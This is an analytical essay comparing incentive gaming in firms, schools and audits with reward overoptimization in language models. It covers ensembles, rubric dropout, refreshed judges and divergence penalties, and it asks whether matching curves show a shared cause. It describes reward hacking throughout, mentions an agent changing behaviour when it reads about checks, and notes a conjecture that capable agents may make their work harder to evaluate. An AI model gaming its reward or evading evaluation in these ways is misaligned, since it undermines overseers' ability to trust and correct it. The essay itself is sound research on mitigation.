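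Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks.

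In an experiment in Brazil, Zamboni and Litschig (2018), *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that temporarily raising local governments' annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 points and the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases by about 10 points. The extra risk had no detectable effect on patients' satisfaction with health care, perhaps because careless consultations are less likely than bad purchases to leave a paper trail.

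Audits deter people who can work out in advance whether gaming is worth the risk. If someone gains g from gaming and has a probability q of being audited and penalized F, gaming is worthwhile only when g is greater than qF. With a 20% chance of an audit, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter gaming.

An audit produces a score too, and officials may change their behavior to improve it. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire* describes auditors in Chile who checked more steps when a public body bought goods at auction than by direct contract. If every step has a 2% chance of a mistake, a purchase with 10 steps has an 18% chance of at least one, and a purchase with 30 steps has a 45% chance. Officials who want a clean record may therefore avoid auctions, the more tightly regulated method.

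### Averaging several judges

Developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their ratings. This is more like getting a second opinion than being audited, because it reduces errors without threatening anyone.

How much it helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of luck in a score, the outcome had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, so two thirds of any gain was real. If m models each have an error like that, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average rating has an error variance of

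0.5 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With five reward models whose errors are uncorrelated, 91% of any gain in the score is real. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, that share falls to 77%, and adding more models can't raise it above 80%. This limit matters because reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports a benefit from ensembles, as its title indicates. *Rubric Dropout* also cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title gives the more cautious conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

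A developer could use the lowest of several reward models' ratings instead of the average. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points, the average is 2 points too high, but the lowest rating is unaffected. If all five overrate confident answers, neither method helps.

A closer counterpart to an audit would be a better judge that checks a random fifth of the answers during training and penalizes tricks. A trick that gains 1 point but has a one-in-five chance of a 6-point penalty would lose 0.2 points on average, so training would make it rarer. As with the Brazilian officials, the expected penalty must exceed the gain, but the model would have to use the trick and be penalized before its behavior changed. Gujarat's auditors knew about the checks from the start. A coding agent that reads about a check in its instructions might also change its behavior before being penalized, but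 testing that would be a different experiment from averaging reward models.

### Rewards that are hard to predict

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham recommended keeping the content of civil service exams secret so that candidates would study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when such secrecy helps an employer. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for them, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants a reasonable amount of work on both. With a simple, openly announced pay formula, the employer can't get workers to do some of each task regardless of which they find easier, even by offering a choice of formulas.

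The employer can instead announce two pay formulas and toss a coin after the work is done to choose between them. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between reading and math. One formula pays $3 for the results of each hour spent on reading and $1 for the results of each hour spent on math, and the other reverses the rates. A teacher who spends all ten hours on math will earn either $30 or $10, while five hours on each guarantees $20. A teacher who dislikes risk will lean toward an even split, but one who cares only about average pay will put every hour into whichever subject is slightly easier.

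Secrecy therefore works only on people who dislike risk, and they want compensation for any risk that remains. Ederer and colleagues show that an open formula is better if the worker has no private information or barely minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need a balance between the tasks. Choosing the formula by coin toss is better when, for example, the worker's preference between the tasks is weak. These results are theoretical and depend on the worker not knowing which formula will apply. The job training program changed its measures several times, but centers knew the new rules and found new ways to game them.

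*Rubric Dropout* appears to apply the same remedy to language models. An AI judge marks answers against a checklist, and at each training step a program randomly leaves out some items when calculating the reward. It leaves out the same items for every answer to a prompt so that the answers remain comparable.

Unlike a teacher, a model in training isn't risk-averse. Training responds to how far an answer's reward exceeds the average for its prompt. If the program drops each item with probability f, this difference is multiplied on average by 1 − f for every answer, so hedging brings no advantage.

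The researchers suggest that dropout works by adding noise. Suppose one answer leads by satisfying a single item worth 5 points, and another leads by satisfying five items worth 1 point each. If the program drops half of the items at random, both leads average 2.5 points, but the single-item lead disappears half the time and the five-item lead only one time in 32. A trick that satisfies one item therefore gets a less consistent reward than a generally better answer. The researchers offer this only as an intuition. The training method also rescales the rewards after dropping items, so the averages may not stay the same.

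The next table compares runs with 8-billion-parameter models. The first row is the medical run described earlier, in which the gold score fell while the training judge's score kept rising.

| Subject | Items dropped | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
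| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The gold score still fell with dropout, but by less. In science, it fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

Chance alone could account for any of the medical gains. The researchers repeated only one of the dropout settings in the comparison, with a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The first run averaged 26.2%, 3 points above the 23.2% without dropout, which is the largest medical gain they report. The second averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from a single pair of runs.

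Many checklists contain several versions of the same item, and any version that remains can keep rewarding the same trick. If a program drops half of the items independently, it drops all three versions of an item only one time in eight. Dropping the versions as a group raises this to one time in two. In six comparisons, grouping raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain relies on the weaker of the two repeated runs. Comparing the earlier run of each method instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

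### Replacing the judge during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning equation to predict how much this would help. Suppose the language model moves a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. They assume that α and β are the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Each stage then improves the gold rating by (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k stages improve it by

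R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term, βd log k, is the gain from refreshing. Refreshing doesn't change the α part of the equation, which includes the loss from selecting for luck. Averaging several judges can reduce that loss, so the two remedies could be useful together.

With the constants used earlier to illustrate the equation (α = 0.847 and β = 0.5), one reward model gives a gold rating of 0.61 at d = 4. Two stages give 2.00, and four give 3.39. At 13 stages the equation predicts 5.74, which is impossible if gold ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, because no method can then gain more than 5.66 at that distance. The equation overestimates the gain from very short stages because its slope is infinite at zero. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some number of stages. For k stages, the same reasoning applied to the best-of-n parabola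 gives d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried refreshing in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write short stories. Another copy of Qwen3-8B was the everyday judge, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 took the place of a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. Cheaper judges achieved these shares of that gain:

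| Everyday judge | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Never refreshed | 8% |
| Refreshed by rewriting its instructions | Up to 35% |
| Refreshed by retraining on the expert's written assessments | About 80% to 100% |

Rewriting the instructions helped little after the first refresh. The judge's agreement with the expert generally didn't return to its original level, so α and β probably weren't constant. Ye and Benton also found overoptimization hard to reverse, which is a problem for any formula that simply adds up the stages.

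In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. The judge that was never refreshed achieved 39% of the possible gain. Rewriting its instructions gave about 35%, while retraining achieved the full gain.

Retraining clearly worked better, but refreshing may not explain the whole difference. The retrained judges began with thousands of expert assessments that the unrefreshed judge never had. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

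When the researchers retrained the story judge on the expert's numerical scores without the written assessments, story quality began to fall within 200 steps of every refresh, even though this judge had as much data as the most successful one. Written reasons may have helped the judge recognize quality in stories it hadn't seen, whereas a score records only how good a particular story was.

Introducing a new school test is the closest institutional counterpart to updating the judge that scores a language model's outputs. A new test can expose inflated scores, as it did in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, but teachers can also learn to prepare pupils for it.

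### Weaker incentives and penalties

An employer can reduce b, and a developer can add a KL penalty. In reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect on the gold rating as stopping training early. At a given distance from the reference policy, it raised the proxy's rating but not the gold rating, which widened the gap between the two ratings. The researchers warn that other training settings might give a different result.

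A penalty of this kind moves the model to another point on the same curve. Similarly, cutting b from 1 to 0.5 in the hypothetical workplace improves the average outcome without making anyone more scrupulous. Choosing the right point still requires measuring the true outcome. When Ye and Benton refreshed judges by changing their instructions, they used most of their expert assessments to watch for a decline and choose between judges.

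A KL penalty also barely restrains rare but hugely overrated answers, such as the earlier ones rated above 1,000, which added only 0.15 nats when a model gave them 1% of the time. A penalty could use the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ² = Σ p_new²/p_old − 1

The reference policy gives such answers about once in a billion tries, so the same change has a χ² of about 100,000. The model's average rating can't rise by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of ratings under the reference policy. In this example σ is 1, so a χ² of 0.15 would limit the rise to 0.39 points. The true outcome has a limit of the same form, so the penalty would also hold back a model that had found rare but truly excellent answers.

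### Leaving the bonus to a manager

An employer can let a manager decide the bonus after looking at the work instead of using a formula. Ederer and colleagues consider a version in which the employer chooses how much each task counts only after seeing the work. Like the coin toss, this encourages workers who dislike risk to put some effort into every task. A manager may also notice a crooked label that the official count doesn't reflect.

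A firm that promises a bonus for good work could save money by claiming that the work was bad. Workers will believe the promise only if keeping their trust is worth more to the firm than the bonus. Suppose their trust is worth $500 a year to the firm, which discounts the future at 10% a year. The trust is then worth $5,000 today, and workers have reason to doubt any promise of a larger bonus. Language models don't raise this problem, because a program applies the training reward automatically.

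Human judgment can also be gamed. Workers may learn to please their manager, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users. But people can notice problems that metrics don't show, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the company released the GPT-4o update.

The remedies for organizations and language models are most alike in how they treat pressure and random error. They differ on deterrence, because none of the reward-model experiments here relied on a model expecting to be caught.

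| Remedy | Pressure on the score | Errors in the score | Expectation of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits with penalties | Little direct change | Corrected where auditors check | Raised |
| Several reward models | No direct change | Reduced where models disagree | None |
| Hidden weights for workers | Spread across tasks | Unchanged | Unchanged, but workers can't tell what will count |
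| Dropping checklist items | Less consistent on any one item | Shared errors remain | None |
| Refreshed reward models | Redirected by the new judge | Reduced on recent kinds of answers | None |
| Lower pay per unit, or a KL or chi-squared penalty | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A manager's judgment | Depends on the size of the bonus | Replaced by the manager's own errors | Raised if the manager can spot gaming |

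## Whether matching curves would show a common mechanism

The reward-model experiments have no counterpart to a worker's fear of being caught, which suggests that workers and language models go wrong for partly different reasons. But suppose a firm tried many different bonuses and found that the true outcome rose and fell along the same curve as the gold rating in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. The match would be strong evidence of a common mechanism only if few other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

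### The case for one mechanism

John and colleagues offer the most ambitious version of this view and call the mechanism "proxy failure". In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for that goal. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid residents for each rat tail. Live rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents began to breed rats. When the payments ended, the breeders let the rats go.

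John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. For a worker packing alarms, keeping a tidier bench might raise both output and quality, checking the label a second time raises only quality, and rushing raises only output. A firm that pays for output hopes for tidier benches, but it also rewards rushing, which leaves less time to recheck labels.

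Gaming a measure doesn't require intent. The same pattern appears when peahens choose peacocks by their tails, when addictive drugs trigger the brain's signals of value, and in machine learning. A blind search that keeps whatever scores highest will eventually find the easiest way to score well.

John and colleagues don't claim that proxies inevitably fail. A proxy can inflate and stay informative, as when every pupil's grade rises but the grades still show who did better. John and colleagues expect proxies to fail more often in more complicated systems, though they say nobody has rigorously tested this.

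The journal printed 20 commentaries with the article. In one, the ecologist Peter Nonacs argues that the peacock's tail isn't a failure. If a peahen's goal is healthy sons, she chooses badly, because big tails make males less healthy. But if her goal is many grandchildren, the tail is an accurate guide, since sons with big tails attract more mates. Tuomas Pernu similarly argues that addiction is a failure for the person but a success for the dopamine system.

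John and colleagues reply that no goal is the "correct" one, and that failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. This answers the objection but makes the thesis harder to refute, because someone can turn a counterexample back into an example by picking another goal. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the true outcome before they see the results, as was done with the hidden inspectors in the Chinese factories and the gold judge in the reward-model experiments.

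Another commentator, Mihnea Moldoveanu, offers a narrower mechanism for firms. Employers hire people who know more about the job than they do, so an employee can usually find a trick that the employer didn't foresee. In his example, a salesperson earns 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above $2 million. The salesperson would earn $400,000 by closing $4 million of deals evenly over a year, but $650,000 by closing them all in one quarter.

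John and colleagues accept that clever agents often cause proxy failure, but say it can also happen without one. Best-of-n supports them, because the language model writes the same kinds of answers at every n. But if Moldoveanu is right about firms, a salesperson finds a way to game the measure by thinking ahead, while best-of-n finds one by drawing more answers. The two would then fit the same general description but differ in how the gaming arises, which is the part an employer or a developer could act on.

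The reply also separates "closed" failure, in which optimization makes the proxy worse, from "open" failure, in which the proxy was poor all along. Relying more on the proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. Courty and Marschke tried to tell the two apart with their before-and-after test for job training centers.

The thesis is plausible in both domains as a claim about direction. But it has no equation, and it fits both a firm whose outcome keeps rising, though more slowly than its score, and a firm whose outcome collapses.

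### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove part of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, and assume that more of each is better. Resources are limited, each feature has a lowest possible level, and the proxy counts only some of the features. If an optimizer raises the proxy to its maximum, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest level.

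The proxy reaches its maximum only when every omitted feature is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could cut an omitted feature a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy measures, which would raise the proxy further.

The argument assumes that increasing any feature uses up resources. In the Indian trial, pupils who got better at reading and math also got better at science, which carried no bonus. If pupils learn some science just by getting better at reading, reducing that learning frees no resources, and the theorem doesn't apply.

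In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when minimizing the omitted features actually does harm. His example has two features, x and y, with a true value of x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has both features at 3.32, for a value of 6.64. Maximizing x alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if the starting state is (3, 3), but a slight gain from 4 if it is (2, 2), even though the same proxy is maximized to the same extent.

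Neth compares the start with the end. We can also follow the value in between if we assume that the optimizer doesn't sacrifice y until it runs out of spare resources:

| x (the measured score) | True value, starting from (2, 2) | True value, starting from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Both paths include overoptimization, but only the path from (3, 3) ends below its starting point. On each path, the value climbs in a straight line and then drops steeply, so neither path is a parabola.

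Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their claim about harm on a condition called compactness. For any given level of true value, it requires that the set of states that reach at least that level within the available resources, ignoring the features' lower limits, be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep cutting one feature forever and make up for it with the others. Under this condition, maximizing a proxy can push the true value below any level, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

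Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It holds in the example even from (2, 2), where the proxy does no net harm because y can't go below zero. It also rules out any true value that has a floor. If we squeeze x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which, the optimizer makes the same choices and the same mistake, yet compactness fails. He proposes two other conditions:

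- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest true value, some omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state that puts it at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance, which holds in the example from either starting point, guarantees that maximizing the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance guarantees that maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than they began. This second condition holds from (3, 3), because 4.25 is less than 6, but fails from (2, 2).

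Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible when the unmeasured features contribute a lot and are in reasonably good condition. This fits a careful workshop better than a school where teachers rarely teach, so the same bonus could do net harm in the workshop but not in the school.

Neth also considers some ways to avoid this problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimizer can reach the best state if the proxy keeps changing to count whichever features currently matter most and least, but this requires someone to be able to measure every feature. Neth prefers to stop optimizing as soon as the true value starts to fall, which requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. On the path from (2, 2), this would preserve a value of 6.

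One mechanism of this kind could operate in both domains without producing matching curves, so a matching curve is the wrong evidence to look for. The theorem holds whatever route the optimizer takes and however fast it moves. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank in true value, so stretching the scale of true value changes the shape of the curve without affecting Actual Balance.

The theorem may not describe reward models very well either. A reward model takes the whole answer as input but scores unusual answers inaccurately, and that error isn't obviously the same as leaving out a feature. Neth acknowledges that proxies can fail in other ways, such as by giving the right features the wrong weights.

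### Effort as a fixed budget

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory directly to AI. An answer has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the language model divides a fixed budget of effort among them all. For each quality, w is how much it really matters and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The model behaves as if the weights were

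- sr + (1 − s)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − s)w for a quality that it doesn't cover

Here s, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the model's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should, and that overall quality falls short of the best possible.

Suppose a model divides 10 units of effort between two equally important qualities, and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluation covers only the first quality, and r and w both equal 1. At s = 0, the model puts 5 units into each, for a total quality of 4.47. At s = 0.5, it puts 8 into the first and 2 into the second, for a total of 4.24. As s approaches 1, the effort put into the second approaches zero and the total approaches 3.16.

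The outcome falls from the start, and in this framework more weight on the evaluation can never improve it, because the agent's effort budget is fixed. The agent always uses all of its effort, so a reward can only redirect that effort.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, pay can also increase total effort. If a teacher would spend only 4 of the 10 units without a bonus, 2 on each subject, the total would be 2.83. If a bonus led the teacher to spend all 10 units, 8 on one subject and 2 on the other, the total would still rise to 4.24. This is closer to what happened in the Indian trial.

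Wang and Huang justify the budget by noting that computation is finite, but a limit matters only if the model reaches it. An answer can become both more accurate and more polite without getting longer, and training can teach a model to use the same computation better. Wang and Huang accept that work on one quality may improve another, but say this weakens the effect without removing it. In best-of-n, total computation grows with n, and selecting among answers doesn't shift effort within any of them.

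A limit did seem to matter in Sahoo and Shenk's run on legal questions, where it often cut off the final answer.

Because the budget is fixed, only the relative sizes of the weights matter, which also undermines one of the paper's predictions. Wang and Huang divide the weight that drives the model's behavior by the true weight, and predict that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever this ratio exceeds 1. Suppose three qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers the first two, and the ratios are 1.1, 5 and 0.5. With square-root returns, the first quality gets less than 5% of the effort instead of the third it should get, even though its ratio is above 1.

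Wang and Huang describe a way the outcome could rise and then fall as the agent becomes more capable, rather than as the reward becomes stronger. They conjecture that past some threshold of capability, an agent may put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They leave experiments to future work.

### From the same curve to the same cause

Anyone inferring a common mechanism from matching curves would have to show that both curves really have the same shape, that few other mechanisms would produce that shape, and that a shared shape is good evidence of a shared cause.

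Establishing the shape is hard because few organizations have tried more than two levels of pay. A fitted equation can also create a peak that isn't there. Suppose a firm's true outcome is 1 − e^(−b), which levels off as pay per unit rises but never falls. A researcher measures it perfectly at five levels of pay and fits a parabola:

| b | True outcome | Fitted parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
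| 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The parabola accounts for 98% of the variation and peaks at b = 3.2, well within the range of the data. An employer who relied on it would stop raising pay too early.

Lind and Mehlum (2010) warn about this mistake in *With or Without U?* They propose testing whether the fitted curve slopes significantly upward at one end of the data and significantly downward at the other. This test is stricter than looking for a peak inside the data, but it still uses the slopes of the fitted parabola. In the example, the fitted slope at b = 4 is −0.16, so with enough workers at each level of pay, the example would pass the test.

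Instead of a parabola, Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, and requires significant slopes in opposite directions. In the example, the outcome still rises between b = 3 and b = 4, so a line through those points slopes upward and the test does not report the false peak. If a firm's data passed this test, they would be good evidence of a downturn, but not of any particular equation.

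Even a real parabola would be weak evidence about its cause. A workforce with evenly spread reluctance to game can produce one in b, and best-of-n produced one in d, for unrelated reasons. More generally, almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak. If the outcome f is highest at pressure p*, then close to p*

f(p) ≈ f(p*) − c(p − p*)²

for some positive constant c. Gao and colleagues' two equations illustrate this. When both peak at a distance of 2, each stays within about 1% of its maximum from 1.8 to 2.2, even though they differ greatly at a distance of 4. Employers and developers try to stay near the peak, so the data they collect in the ordinary course of business will be the least informative about the shape.

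Different curves wouldn't rule out a common mechanism. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced curves with different equations when optimizing against the same kind of reward model. In Neth's example, the curve changes with the starting point even though the proxy and the limit on resources stay the same.

### When unlike systems share a curve

There is a good reply to this skepticism from physics, where some very different systems do follow the same curve and physicists know why. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapor shrinks to zero as they are heated toward their critical temperature, and so does the magnetization of certain magnets as they are heated toward theirs. Very close to the critical temperature, both quantities are proportional to roughly the cube root of the remaining temperature difference.

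Physicists call this universality. Near the critical temperature, fluctuations spread over distances much larger than a molecule, so the exponent doesn't depend on the details of the molecules, only on a few general features such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system. An unusual exponent is also much less likely to arise by chance than a rounded peak.

But universality doesn't show that molecules in a fluid interact in the same way as atoms in a magnet. The details of those interactions don't affect the exponent, so the exponent reveals very little about them. Employers and developers need to know the details of how gaming happens, because remedies act on those details. They could use a universal curve to predict roughly what more pressure would do, but not to decide whether to hire auditors or train more reward models.

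Philosophers of science have asked a related question about black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit faint radiation, which nobody can get close enough to check. Physicists can instead make a fluid flow faster than sound, so that sound waves can't escape from part of it, and look for a matching emission of sound. Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that such an experiment can support Hawking's prediction, but only if there is independent reason, beyond the shared equations, to think that the effect doesn't depend on the details that differ between fluids and black holes.

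By this standard, results from language models would support a claim about firms only if an equation described both models and firms well and other evidence showed that the differences between them didn't matter. The best-of-n equation for language models has passed one real test, out to 60,000 draws, but no equation for firms has passed a similar test. Some of the differences probably matter, since workers can foresee an audit, whereas a fixed reward model's ratings can't change in anticipation of one.

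Extreme value theory may be the closest thing to a universality argument here. Under fairly mild conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distributions, wherever the draws come from. This could explain why the winning scores look alike in a sales contest and in best-of-n sampling. The theory doesn't cover the true outcome behind those scores, or workers who change what they do when the prize gets bigger.

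The comparison with black holes is also limited. Physicists use fluids because they can't experiment on black holes, but researchers can experiment on firms.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

A successful prediction would be much better evidence than a good fit. If pay per unit is proportional to d, the prediction doesn't even require converting one into the other, because each of Gao and colleagues' equations fixes the ratios between points on the curve. Suppose a firm's outcome improves most at a bonus of $4 per unit. The equations then predict these shares of that improvement:

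| Bonus per unit | Best-of-n equation | Reinforcement-learning equation |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 75% | 85% |
| $4 | 100% | 100% |
| $6 | 75% | 89% |
| $8 | 0% | 61% |

The most informative experiment is therefore to set the bonus at twice its best level, though few firms would want to do that for long. If the prediction failed, the equation could be wrong, or pay might not be proportional to d. If the best-of-n prediction succeeded, the reason might be that the firm's workers vary evenly in their reluctance to game, because that workforce would produce the same numbers up to $8. The two explanations would give different results only above $8, once every worker was gaming.

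Changing a suspected cause in both domains would tell us more:

| Suspected cause | Change at a firm | Change for a language model | Result if the cause is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the score | Average five separate measurements before picking winners | Average five separately trained reward models | The gap narrows by the predicted amount in both |
| Limited effort | Allow more time per unit, with the same bonus | Raise the length limit, with the same reward | The neglected qualities recover in both |
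| Unfamiliar cases | Have experts review recent unusual work and revise the score | Collect new comparisons of recent answers and retrain the reward model | The outcome starts to fall later in both |

The size of the response matters, because almost any improvement in a score will help a little. For luck, the theory predicts that the real share of a gain should rise from two thirds to 91% in a sales team, as in the earlier calculation for five reward models, if the team's measurements have independent errors of the same size. If the share reached only 70%, the team would probably have a problem other than luck, or measurements that shared their errors. There are no such exact predictions yet for the other two causes, so a match there would be weaker evidence.

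Workers given more time per unit might use it to rest or to find better ways to game the incentive, so researchers would have to observe how they used it. Raising a language model's length limit is a cleaner change, because everything else about the training can stay the same.

Detection risk could distinguish the two mechanisms even if their curves matched perfectly. If managers announce random checks with penalties, workers who game deliberately may stop before any check takes place. In best-of-n with a fixed reward model, announcing a check to the developers wouldn't change which answers are selected, because the same answers would still get the same ratings. If the firm's curve moved after the announcement, at least part of its gaming would depend on workers anticipating consequences, which best-of-n doesn't involve.

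To test this, researchers would announce the checks at randomly chosen sites, keep the bonus the same everywhere, and send hidden inspectors to every site. Without the inspectors, they couldn't tell whether a lower score meant less gaming or less work.
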